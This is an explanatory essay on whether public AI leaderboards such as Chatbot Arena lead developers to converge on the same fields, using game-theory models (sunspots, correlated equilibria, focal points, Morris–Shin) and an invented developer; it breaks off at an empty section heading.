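# Do public AI rankings make developers act alike, whatever they reveal about quality?

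## What public AI rankings are and how they can change behaviour

A public AI ranking is a published list that orders AI systems, or the companies that make them, by score. Most of the systems listed are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers, computer code and other material. Because anyone can look at the list, each developer sees its own place and its rivals' places, and knows that its rivals see them too. A private test, which one company runs on its own model and keeps to itself, doesn't give developers this shared knowledge, even if it measures the same thing.

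### How a score becomes a rank

Most rankings start from a benchmark. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark as a set of test data and a metric, which researchers use together to represent some task or ability and to compare models. The test data are questions or tasks, usually with the desired answers, and developers should keep them out of a model's training. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number, such as the percentage correct. A leaderboard is a regularly updated table of these numbers, with the best at the top. People in the field call the top result the "state of the art".

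The most common kind of benchmark is a fixed test with right answers. MMLU, for example, is a large multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects. Such tests cost little and anyone can repeat them, but a score is only an estimate. If a model would get 80% of all possible questions of some kind right, it will typically score between 77% and 83% on a sample of 200. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) argues that the model in first place on a leaderboard has therefore probably been lucky as well as good, so the top score tends to overstate that model's performance. Many leaderboards also combine several tests into one ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as an election in which each test is a voter and each model is a candidate, and examines how many of the tests a developer would have to train on to put its model first.

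Other rankings don't use an answer key. Researchers at three Californian universities opened the website Chatbot Arena in 2023, and a company now runs it under the name Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any question, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

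Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a number and calculates the odds of any match from the difference between two numbers. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in ratings is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against a third model, C, then A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69 votes in 100, because adding rating differences multiplies the odds. The formula gives this prediction even if no visitor ever compared A and C. Real votes never fit this neatly, so the software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Arena then converts the ratings to a scale like the one in chess, where a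 lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and the 60–40 gap is about 70 points.

The formula is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings imply. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking.

A model's rank is one plus the number of models with a higher rating, however small the difference. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's overall standings for 23–29 November 2026. The first model had 1527 points (plus or minus 10), the second 1520 (±5), the fifth 1507 (±6) and the tenth 1501 (±4). By the formula, voters should prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time. Chiang and colleagues also describe a more cautious rank, which counts only the rivals whose whole margin of error lies above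 the model's own. Applied to that week's published margins, this rule would tie the top four models for first place and rank the fifth model third and the tenth fourth.

Safety practices need another method, since a company's conduct has no answer key and few visitors to a website could judge it. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, converts the letters into numbers on the American school scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The experts worked from public documents and a survey of the companies. Only five of the nine completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A low grade may therefore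 partly reflect how little a company discloses. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure".

All of these scores differ from quality, which is how well a system serves people's uses for it, including how safely. Arena's votes record which of two answers visitors preferred. A test of 200 algebra problems measures performance on algebra problems, but a school that wants a patient tutor also needs to know whether the system is patient. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition. The safety grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out.

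### Where developers can aim at a test

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, and this stage takes the most data and computing power. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that post-training takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, and that developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A developer that wants a higher score on a test will usually spend less by doing more post-training than by training a new model from scratch.

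Post-training methods match the kinds of ranking fairly closely. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen material from one field, which may be much like the questions in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model positive feedback when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, as in mathematics or coding, and fixed tests score the same kind of answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, and Arena's visitors vote for the answers they prefer. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that developers now use post-training so heavily to fit models to specific benchmarks that the field has almost returned to training a separate model for each task.

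Developers can also learn what voters prefer before they choose which version of a model to release. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies put unreleased models on the site under codenames, often in several variants, and Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses.

None of this is improper in itself. Training on thousands of programming exercises may make a model better at programming, or it may teach the model little beyond patterns specific to one test. The score alone does not show which has happened.

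### Who reads the rankings

Developers are the first to read public AI rankings. Arena, then called LMArena, told visitors that their votes had "already changed how models are trained" and which models companies release. Arena has an interest in appearing influential, but developers do spend money to improve their scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

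Buyers use rankings to narrow the field, but it is hard to say how much. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched Arena's ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic they could match. This is equally consistent with buyers following the ranking and with buyers never looking at it but liking the same models as Arena's voters. Interviews suggest that rankings have less influence. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers. Five had barely heard of leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted. Those who knew the rankings consulted them despite distrusting them. Eight people at or near one university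 cannot represent the market, but their answers are a reason not to assume that everyone follows the rankings.

Investors see the scores in companies' announcements of new models. Officials have also begun to rely on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues explain that, under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk", a classification that carries extra duties.

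### Four routes from a rank to a decision

Harrow, an invented developer, has a model that drops from second place to fifth on a well-known ranking. In the November standings, second and fifth place were 13 points apart, so voters would prefer the second model to the fifth about 52 times in 100. The three models that overtook Harrow's all gained most in coding. Harrow had planned to focus its next round of post-training on creative writing, but it now switches to coding. It could have any of four reasons.

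Harrow may have learned something about quality. Its engineers thought their model was as good at coding as anyone's, but the published category scores made them doubt it, so they tested the model on customers' own programs and fixed the faults they found. This is an information effect, a change in behaviour caused by a change in belief about quality. A private test with the same result would have led to the same repairs.

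Money could also lead Harrow to make the switch without any such discovery. Suppose its engineers have good tests of their own, know that the model is as strong as ever, and attribute its fall in rank to chance. The sales staff still report that two large customers will consider only the top three, and an investor wants an explanation. Harrow works on coding to regain its rank and the income that comes with it, which makes this a reward effect. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a mathematical study of how to combine test items into one score, assumes such a reward but does not measure it. In its account of two competing developers, the top model draws a disproportionate share of attention, traffic and contracts.

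A ranking could change Harrow's plans even if its opinion of every model stayed the same and no customer cared about rank. Its managers would still have to guess what the other developers will do next. Because everyone has seen coding decide the order, they would expect the other companies to work on coding next, and the makers of programming tools, the suppliers of training data and the best engineers to gather around coding models. A company that stayed with creative writing would have to do without them. Harrow would therefore move to coding because it expects the others to, and they would reason the same way about Harrow. This is a coordination effect, in which the ranking changes what each developer expects of the others but not its beliefs about quality. Raman and colleagues similarly describe public evaluation as a "common signal" that gives competitors a "shared target". However,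 a developer that expects a crowd in coding might decide to stay out of it.

Finally, Harrow can use the table to decide whom to copy. Its engineers read the leader's technical reports, adopt its training recipe and make their own model's answers longer and tidier because the leader's are. They can do this without understanding why the leader wins. Imitation often mixes with the other motives, because Harrow may copy the leader because it believes the leader's model is better, or only because its style wins votes.

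An outsider sees the same thing in every case: Harrow gave up creative writing and joined the others in coding.

### The question

If the ranking's operator announced, and everyone believed, that this month's scores were random numbers, the list would still be public and some company would still be at the top. But it would be an uninformative signal, a public announcement that doesn't change beliefs about quality. Harrow's engineers would have no reason to doubt their model or to think the leader worth copying. Customers would have little reason to pay for a high rank, unless they expected other customers to keep doing so. But if Harrow's managers still expected everyone else to turn to coding, they might turn to coding too.

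This section considers the claim that public rankings would make developers act alike even if the rankings revealed nothing about quality. Real rankings do reveal something about quality, and the claim does not require otherwise. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's votes agreed well with experts' judgements. There is a proof in game theory that an uninformative signal can coordinate people, but evidence is needed to establish whether AI developers behave this way.

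Two models can be alike in overall level while one is stronger in mathematics and the other in writing. Raman and colleagues distinguish this from monoculture, in which competing models have nearly the same capability profile, meaning the same relative strengths across categories. Developers would resemble one another to some degree even without a ranking, because they draw on much of the same research and sell to many of the same customers. Measuring the effect of a public ranking therefore means comparing what developers do with it to what they would have done without it, and nobody observes the latter directly. Raman and colleagues followed the Arena ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, and they state that their data cannot establish that evaluation caused the patterns they found.

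## How a ranking can coordinate without revealing anything about quality

A short formula makes the idea of an uninformative signal exact. Let Q stand for everything that determines how good each AI system is and how much a developer could achieve by working in each field, and let S stand for the published list. The list is uninformative if, for every list *s* that might appear,

Pr(Q | S = *s*) = Pr(Q).

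Reading the list changes no beliefs about quality. A coordination effect occurs if developers nevertheless choose differently after one list than after another.

Economists studied this possibility long before AI leaderboards existed. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) called people's tastes, possessions and means of production the "fundamentals" of an economy. An intrinsic variable affects these fundamentals, as rainfall does by changing the harvest. An extrinsic variable affects none of them, and Cass and Shell called such a variable sunspot activity. Shell (2007), in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, explains the name as a joke about Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who seriously tried to explain the business cycle by spots on the sun. Sunspots "matter" if anyone's consumption depends on them. A leaderboard of random numbers would be a sunspot in this sense for AI developers.

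### Two developers and a coin

Harrow, the invented developer that dropped to fifth place, now has only one rival, Linden. Each can afford one large project this year, in coding or in conversation. The two fields are equally valuable, and the companies must choose without consulting each other. If they choose the same field, they benefit from the same toolmakers, data suppliers and trained engineers, and each earns 3. If they choose different fields, each earns 1.

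If both companies choose coding, neither would gain by changing its own choice alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if both choose conversation. In a third equilibrium, each company picks at random. If Linden chooses coding with probability *p*, Harrow expects to earn 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from coding and 3 − 2*p* from conversation. These are equal only when *p* is one half. The companies then match half the time, and each earns 2 on average.

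Now suppose a website ranks the two fields by coin toss, with coding first for heads and conversation first for tails, and everyone knows this. If Harrow expects Linden to work on the field listed first, Harrow earns 3 by choosing the same field and 1 by choosing the other. Linden is in the same position. Both can follow the list and earn 3, although neither has learned anything about coding or conversation.

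Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defines it as follows. Chance picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player that player's own part of it. The combination is in equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the suggestion while the others obey theirs. With two players, write *p*(*a*, *b*) for the probability that chance suggests *a* to the first player and *b* to the second, and *u*(*a*, *b*) for what the first player then earns. For every suggested action *a* and every alternative *a′*, it must be true that

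Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) *u*(*a′*, *b*),

where the sum runs over everything chance might have suggested to the second player, and the same must hold with the players' roles reversed. The coin suggests coding to both companies half the time and never suggests different fields, so for coding the condition is ½ × 3 ≥ ½ × 1. It is the same for conversation.

The players needn't have identical interests. In the "battle of the sexes", one of Aumann's examples, two people want to make the same choice, but one earns 2 and the other 1 if both choose the first option, and the reverse if both choose the second. They can still coordinate by using a coin toss to suggest an option to both. Each can work out what the other was told, and would earn nothing by choosing differently.

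Harrow and Linden don't have to follow the coin. They could both ignore the website and always choose coding, and then neither would gain by starting to read it. Cass and Shell likewise prove that their economy always has an equilibrium in which sunspots do not matter. And if the two companies had settled on coding years ago, they would already earn 3, and the coin could not increase their earnings. The theory therefore shows that following a meaningless ranking can be rational, not that any developer will do it.

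### Changing the payoffs

The result depends on the numbers. The table gives Harrow's earnings in the original game and in two variations. Linden's earnings are the mirror image.

| Choices | Matching pays | Differing pays | Coding always pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose coding | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Both choose conversation | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Harrow coding, Linden conversation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Harrow conversation, Linden coding | 1 | 3 | 1 |

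The website's list points both companies to the same field, so it cannot coordinate them when they earn more in different fields, perhaps because two companies in one field take each other's customers. If coding is first on the list and Linden follows it, Harrow earns 1 by joining Linden and 3 by staying out of coding.

The two companies could instead follow a list that used the coin to list one company under coding and the other under conversation. Each would then earn 3, compared with 2 from choosing at random. So the coordination effect can also lead developers to make different choices. An overall leaderboard with a coding model at the top gives every developer the same target, but a page with separate winners for coding and conversation might lead each winner to focus on the field it won.

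Pricing programs have divided a market in this way in simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated two firms whose programs learned by trial and error what to charge customers who arrived one at a time. Each customer had a label, which in the simplest version revealed nothing about what the customer would pay. Ordinary price competition would have left both firms with no profit. Instead, each program came to dominate sales to customers with certain labels and charged them high prices, while the two competed hard for everyone else. The programs were less able to keep prices high when there were more labels. A company's managers may not behave like these simple learning programs, but the simulations show that uninformative labels can still help rivals avoid competing for some customers.

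In the table's last column, coding brings in an extra 3 whatever the rival does. Even if the list puts conversation first, Harrow earns more from coding (6 rather than 1 if Linden chooses coding, and 4 rather than 3 if Linden chooses conversation). The same is true for Linden, so both ignore the list.

Aumann makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by refusing to cooperate. In his version, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both refuse. If only one refuses, that player earns 6 and the other earns 0. If a coin toss decided which player cooperated and which refused, each would earn 3 on average. But the player chosen to cooperate could earn 1 instead of 0 by refusing, so the players would not keep to the arrangement.

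Suppose coding has a smaller advantage and brings in only 1 extra. The companies then earn 4 each if both choose coding and 3 each if both choose conversation, and a company alone in coding earns 2. If conversation comes first on the list and Harrow is sure that Linden will follow the list, Harrow earns 3 by following it too and 2 by choosing coding. A coin toss that puts conversation first can therefore lead both companies to choose it, even though both know that coding is the better field.

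If coding brings in an extra *b*, Harrow would need more confidence that Linden will choose conversation before choosing it too. Let *r* be the probability Harrow gives to Linden choosing conversation. Conversation is then the better choice for Harrow only when *r* is greater than (2 + *b*)/4. This threshold is 1/2 when the fields are equally valuable and 3/4 when *b* is 1. When *b* is 2 or more, Harrow has no reason to prefer conversation, even if certain that Linden will choose it.

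### Choosing among equilibria

In the original game, the list is useful because there are several equilibria and the companies need a way to arrive at the same one. After both companies read the list, each makes its best choice given what the other will do, just as it would without the list. A public list can therefore pick out one of the game's existing equilibria, but it cannot add a new one.

Private suggestions can achieve more than public ones, as Aumann shows with a game called chicken. Each player can be mild or bold. Two mild players earn 6 each, a bold player facing a mild one earns 7 and leaves the other with 2, and two bold players earn nothing. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each earns 4⅔ on average. Suppose instead that chance picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both players are mild, only the first is bold, or only the second is bold. Each player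 learns only their own part. A player told to be mild doesn't know what the other was told, and expects 4 from obeying and 3½ from disobeying. A player told to be bold knows that the other was told to be mild, and expects 7 from obeying and 6 from disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average. A public leaderboard couldn't do this, because each player would also see the other's suggestion.

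Markets are more complicated, because prices and incomes can also change with the signal. In Cass and Shell's economy, the older generation can trade before anyone observes the sunspots, and can buy securities that pay out if sunspots appear. Sunspots can affect what people consume because the younger generation is born too late to buy these securities. If everyone could trade this early and agreed on the odds, sunspots would have no effect on consumption. In the simplest cases, the sunspots select one of several ordinary equilibria, as the coin does for Harrow and Linden. But an appendix presents an economy that has only one ordinary equilibrium and at least one other equilibrium in which sunspots affect consumption.

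Outside randomness can therefore affect some markets even without several ordinary equilibria, and Shell says that most sunspot equilibria are more than lotteries over ordinary ones. Economists' models differ on this, however. In the small economy of *Correlated equilibria and sunspots* (1987), outside randomness produces new prices only if people observe it differently. Two developers who read the same web page and have no securities to trade on it are closer to the coin-toss game, where the ranking can only select among equilibria that already exist.

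A bank run shows how much the selection can matter. A bank promises depositors their money on demand, although it cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors therefore have reason to wait if they expect the others to wait, but to withdraw first if they expect a run. Shell describes later work with Peck in which a sunspot sets off a run without any change in the bank's investments. The depositors know of this danger when they hand over their money, but they still deposit if the chance of a run is small enough.

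A real ranking is rarely a pure sunspot, since it nearly always reveals at least a little about quality. The pure case is still useful because of a result by Manuelli and Peck, which Shell reports. They start from an economy in which a random event affects the fundamentals, and shrink that effect towards zero. The limit can be a sunspot equilibrium, so the event can keep influencing behaviour as its effect on the fundamentals disappears. Partly informative scores raise further problems, because developers have to weigh them against their own private tests.

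### Why anyone would look at the list

The mathematics does not determine which rule Harrow and Linden will use. They could coordinate by the coin, the date or the alphabet, or agree to choose whichever field comes last on the list, so something has to lead them both to the same rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called an option a focal point if it stands out to each person as the one that others will also expect people to choose. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, and 36 chose heads. He also asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if they had not arranged a place, and more than half chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and many of these people may have lived in nearby New Haven.

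Another of Schelling's puzzles closely resembles a leaderboard. In the first round of an election, Robinson has 29 votes, Jones 28, Smith 19, Brown 15 and White 9. In the second round, no voter cares who wins, but everyone who votes for the majority winner will receive a reward, and everyone knows this. Of the 22 people who tried the puzzle, 20 voted for Robinson, though he led by only one vote. Schelling then gave Robinson and Jones 28 votes each, expecting the tie to make coordination harder. Jones received 16 of the 18 votes, apparently because his name came earlier on the list. Someone who only wants to vote with the majority can choose a candidate for his place on a list, whatever his merits.

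A focal point also needs to be unique, or close to it. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Developers face the same difficulty when they can consult dozens of AI benchmarks with different models at the top. To coordinate, they need one leaderboard to be more prominent than the rest, or a shared idea of which one to follow.

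People can coordinate on an obvious option even when it favours one of them. Schelling imagines two parachutists who must meet but would each rather not walk far. If their map shows one obvious meeting place, both go there, even though one has to walk farther, because they could not expect to meet anywhere else. He also describes a bystander who starts directing cars in a traffic jam. The bystander has "only the power of suggestion", but even the drivers who have to wait do better by obeying than by remaining stuck. Similarly, a ranking that puts coding first would favour a developer with a strong coding team, but a developer with a weaker team might still follow the ranking because it expected everyone else to.

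The list must be public as well as prominent. If the website sent the result of its coin toss only to Harrow, Linden would still choose at random and Harrow would still earn 2. If it sent the result to each company separately, and neither knew the other had received it, neither would have a reason to expect the other to act on it. Aumann calls a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A well-known web page comes close to this. Harrow needs somewhat less than common knowledge, because if the fields are equally valuable, it only has to think that Linden is more likely than not to follow the list. But Harrow thinks so because Linden expects the same of Harrow, and a page that both are sure to have seen supports both expectations.

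### Herds and common causes

Companies can also end up in the same field in other ways. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two restaurants. They all know that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one and restaurant B a 49 per cent chance. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's tip from this choice. Her own tip for B cancels it out, leaving the original odds, so she also goes to A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All hundred people eat at A, although their tips, taken together, make it almost certain that B is better. Bikhchandani,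 Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar theory in the same year.

People in this herd copy others because they think the others may know something. A full restaurant doesn't improve anyone's dinner, so if a trustworthy critic announced that B was better, the next person would go to B. Harrow and Linden already know that the two fields are equally good, but they still follow the coin. Linden would be herding if it entered coding because it thought Harrow had discovered a demand for it. The coordination effect requires only that Linden expect Harrow to be in coding and want to be there too.

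A common cause can make companies act alike whatever they expect their rivals to do. If a new chip halves the cost of training coding models, Harrow and Linden may both turn to coding in the same month. In Cass and Shell's terms, the chip is intrinsic, like rainfall. Each company would have made the same move even if it believed its rival had not heard of the chip. If a new leaderboard appears that month, an outsider could easily mistake it for the cause.

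### What the list does reveal

A ranking must give people some information to change what they do, and the coin-toss ranking gives developers information about each other's choices. It is "uninformative" only about quality. Before reading it, Harrow thought Linden equally likely to choose either field. Afterwards, Harrow is nearly certain which one Linden will choose. Shell describes a business owner as uncertain about the moves of customers and rivals, who are in turn uncertain about the owner's moves. A public signal can reduce this uncertainty without reducing uncertainty about anything else.

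A hospital deciding which model to buy would learn nothing about the models' quality from the coin-toss ranking. But a firm that sells training data could use the ranking to predict what developers will soon order, as long as developers follow it.

The ranking might even seem to have been right about quality. If it puts coding first and both companies spend a year on coding, both will probably have better coding models at the end. Someone who compared the old ranking with the new models could conclude that it had identified the most promising field, when the models improved because both companies had followed the ranking.

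### Whether rivals would want to match

Competitors often have good reasons to be different. In a discussion of Schelling's work, the economist Janssen notes that unpredictability is the main guide to rational play in zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games the reverse may be true. *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews cases in which shared signals don't help. In two-person zero-sum games, no correlated equilibrium gives both players more than they could earn without the signal. The review also covers a standard model in which a few firms choose how much to produce, with constant costs and a price that falls steadily as total output rises. The model's only correlated equilibrium is the ordinary one, so the firms would ignore any shared signal. If AI developers competed only in ways like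 these, a meaningless ranking could not coordinate them.

The coin-toss game assumes that companies gain from matching. Suppose a company alone in its field earns 1. Sharing the field adds *g*, through shared tools, suppliers and trained staff, and subtracts *c*, because rivals divide the customers. Each company that matches then earns 1 + *g* − *c*. With *g* at 3 and *c* at 1, this gives the 3 in the original game. If *c* is larger than *g*, each company would rather have a field to itself, and a list that names one field will not lead them to choose the same one.

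Banerjee distinguishes his own theory from two other general reasons people may gain from doing what others do. The first is that some activities are more worthwhile when others do related things, as with technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. AI developers might gain in this way if makers of programming tools supported only the kind of model that most companies offered. The second is reputation. In a theory that Banerjee attributes to Scharfstein and Stein, managers earn rewards for convincing someone else that they are right. Investors may be more forgiving of an AI manager who loses money on coding in a year when every rival does the same than of one who alone loses money on conversation. Payment for a high rank could also draw companies into one field, but that would be a reward effect.

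None of this measures *g* for AI developers, and *g* probably varies between decisions. If two companies let customers' software connect to their models in the same way, they save everyone work and lose little, though customers can leave more easily. But companies that build the same specialised assistant for the same few hospitals mostly take business from each other. A ranking with no information about quality is therefore more likely to make developers act alike in the first kind of decision than in the second.

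## Why a weak public score can get too much weight

A coin toss is an extreme case. Real leaderboards contain some information about quality, though often less than a developer already has from its own tests. Harrow would be right to give such a leaderboard a little weight. If it also wants to end up close to its competitors, it will give the leaderboard more weight than that information justifies, and its competitors will do the same.

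Morris and Shin (2002) built the standard model of this problem in *Social Value of Public Information*. They had central banks and financial markets in mind, and they took the idea from Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. The model can also describe many AI developers, each deciding what share of its post-training budget to spend on coding.

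### Being right and being close

Call the best share θ. It is the same for every developer, and nobody knows exactly what it is. Developer *i* chooses a share *a*ᵢ and loses something if this is far from θ. It also loses something if its share is far from the other developers' shares. Write *L*ᵢ for the average squared distance between its share and everyone else's, and *L̄* for the average of *L*ᵢ over all developers. The payoff is

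−(1 − *r*)(*a*ᵢ − θ)² − *r*(*L*ᵢ − *L̄*),

where *r*, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to be close. Because the formula subtracts *L̄*, a developer gains only by being closer to the crowd than the others are. One developer's gain is another's loss, so closeness adds nothing to the total. The best choice for each developer is 1 − *r* times its estimate of θ plus *r* times its estimate of the average share.

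Each developer has two clues to θ. The public score *y* equals θ plus an error that is the same for every developer. The developer's private knowledge *x*ᵢ, from internal tests and customers, equals θ plus an error specific to that developer. A clue's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. The public score has precision α, and private knowledge has precision β. A developer that cared only about accuracy would weight each clue in proportion to its precision, so the public score would get a weight of α/(α + β).

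Now suppose all the other developers give the public score a weight of *w*. Their private errors cancel out on average, so the average share is *wy* + (1 − *w*)θ. Harrow puts its own estimate of θ into this expression, and its best share is then (1 − *rw*) times that estimate plus *rwy*. The estimate itself already gives *y* a weight of α/(α + β), so Harrow's total weight on the public score is

(1 − *rw*) α/(α + β) + *rw*.

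In equilibrium Harrow does the same as everyone else, so this must equal *w*. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = α/(α + β(1 − *r*)).

Morris and Shin show that this is the only equilibrium. The wish to be close changes the weights exactly as if each developer's own tests had become less precise, with β(1 − *r*) in place of β. It changes how developers use their beliefs about θ, but not the beliefs themselves. Of the weight on the public score, α/(α + β) is therefore an information effect, and the rest is a coordination effect.

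The public score gets extra weight because it is a better guide to what other people think than to θ. If α is 1 and β is 10, Harrow gives the public score a weight of 9% when estimating θ, 17% when estimating what the others believe, and 25% when estimating what they think the others believe. Each further step brings the estimate closer to the public score, since that is the only clue they all share.

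### A worked example

This example puts invented numbers into Morris and Shin's formulas. Let *r* be 0.75. Let β be 10 and α be 1, so the public score's typical error is about three times that of a developer's own knowledge. Suppose Harrow's research points to spending 30% of the budget on coding and the ranking points to 52%. If Harrow weighed the two by accuracy alone, it would spend 32%. In equilibrium it spends about 36%.

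The average loss from being wrong is *w*²/α + (1 − *w*)²/β. The first term is the squared error from the public score, and the second is the squared error from private knowledge. The table gives this loss for several levels of public precision.

| α | Weight warranted by accuracy | Weight in equilibrium | Loss at warranted weight | Loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
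| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.099 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.068 |

With α at 1, developers would reduce their loss from 0.100 to 0.091 if they all gave the score its warranted weight. They give it more, so their loss rises to 0.133, and it returns to 0.100 only when the score is five times as precise. No developer is making a mistake, because if Harrow alone cut its weight to 0.09, it would choose a more accurate share but lose more by being farther from the others than it gained in accuracy.

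When α is 0, the coordination effect disappears. Suppose the others gave a meaningless number a weight of 0.4. Harrow's best response would be *r* times that, or 0.3. If everyone reasoned this way, the weight would fall to 0.225 and eventually to 0, because each developer also wants to stay near its own estimate of θ. In the coin-toss game, Harrow had no such reason not to match the others, because it knew both fields were equally good.

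Morris and Shin's model therefore supports the claim that a ranking which reveals very little can influence developers more than its content warrants, but not the claim that a ranking which reveals nothing would make them act alike. The less informative the score is, the closer its equilibrium weight comes to 1/(1 − *r*) times the warranted weight, which is four times when *r* is 0.75.

Which claim applies depends partly on the kind of decision. A company can change a budget share a little at a time, but it may have to either enter a field or stay out. Morris and Shin mention related models, called global games, for such yes-or-no choices. These models have several equilibria if everyone knows the fundamentals, but only one if private information is accurate enough compared with public information. Good internal tests could thus remove the conditions in which a pure coin toss matters.

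### When a better score makes things worse

Putting the equilibrium weight into the loss gives

loss = (α + β(1 − *r*)²)/(α + β(1 − *r*))².

The derivative with respect to α has the same sign as β(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1) − α. A small improvement in the public score thus raises the loss only if

α < β(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1).

This can happen only if *r* is greater than one half. The product (1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1) is largest when *r* is three quarters, where it equals one eighth, so α must be below β/8 whatever *r* is. In the example the threshold is 1.25. When α is between 1.25 and 5, making the score more precise helps the developers, but they would still be better off with no score.

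More precise private knowledge always reduces the loss. But Morris and Shin point out that the better informed people already are, the more precise a public signal has to be before it helps. If there is a limit to how precise the publisher can make the signal, the best policy is either to publish at that limit or to publish nothing.

Giving the public score too much weight does more harm to the accuracy of the industry's average choice than to that of a single developer's, because private errors tend to cancel out in the average and the public error doesn't. With ten developers and the same numbers as before, the average would be closest to θ if the public score's weight were only about 1%. The equilibrium weight of 29% raises the average's loss by about 0.077 compared with that best weight. The corresponding increase for a single developer's choice is 0.042.

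### How narrow the harmful range is

Svensson's (2006) comment on Morris and Shin, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted their mathematics but argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. More public information does harm only if people care more about matching each other than about being right and the variance of the public error is more than eight times that of the private error. Eight is the threshold most favourable to Morris and Shin. If *r* is 5/8 or 7/8, the threshold rises to almost eleven.

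Svensson also compared publishing a signal with publishing nothing. Publishing is better whenever α is above β(2*r* − 1), which is always less than β. Publishing a signal as precise as private knowledge is therefore better than publishing nothing, whatever the value of *r*. He thought central banks would easily meet this condition because they spend far more on analysing the economy than any private party, and he cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He added that a world with no public information is hypothetical.

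Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply in the same journal, but noted that when *r* is close to 1, a public signal must be nearly as precise as private knowledge to be better than none. At an *r* of 0.95, for instance, it must be at least 90% as precise.

They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are independent. In their example, two people's private signals share a common error, perhaps because both have absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom. A central bank has two sources, one of which also contains this error, and it can publish either its best estimate from both sources or an estimate from only the source without the common error. When the other source contains the common error at full strength and *r* is one half, the combined estimate has half the variance of the single-source estimate, but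 their formula gives a higher loss for publishing it (0.389 rather than 0.347). Svensson preferred a version in which the bank's source contains only half as much of the common error, and in that version publishing the combined estimate reduces the loss.

James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, sided with Morris and Shin. They found that the case against disclosure becomes much stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly. This matters little for a website that only publishes scores, but it might matter for a government that both grades and regulates AI companies.

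### Whether acting alike has value

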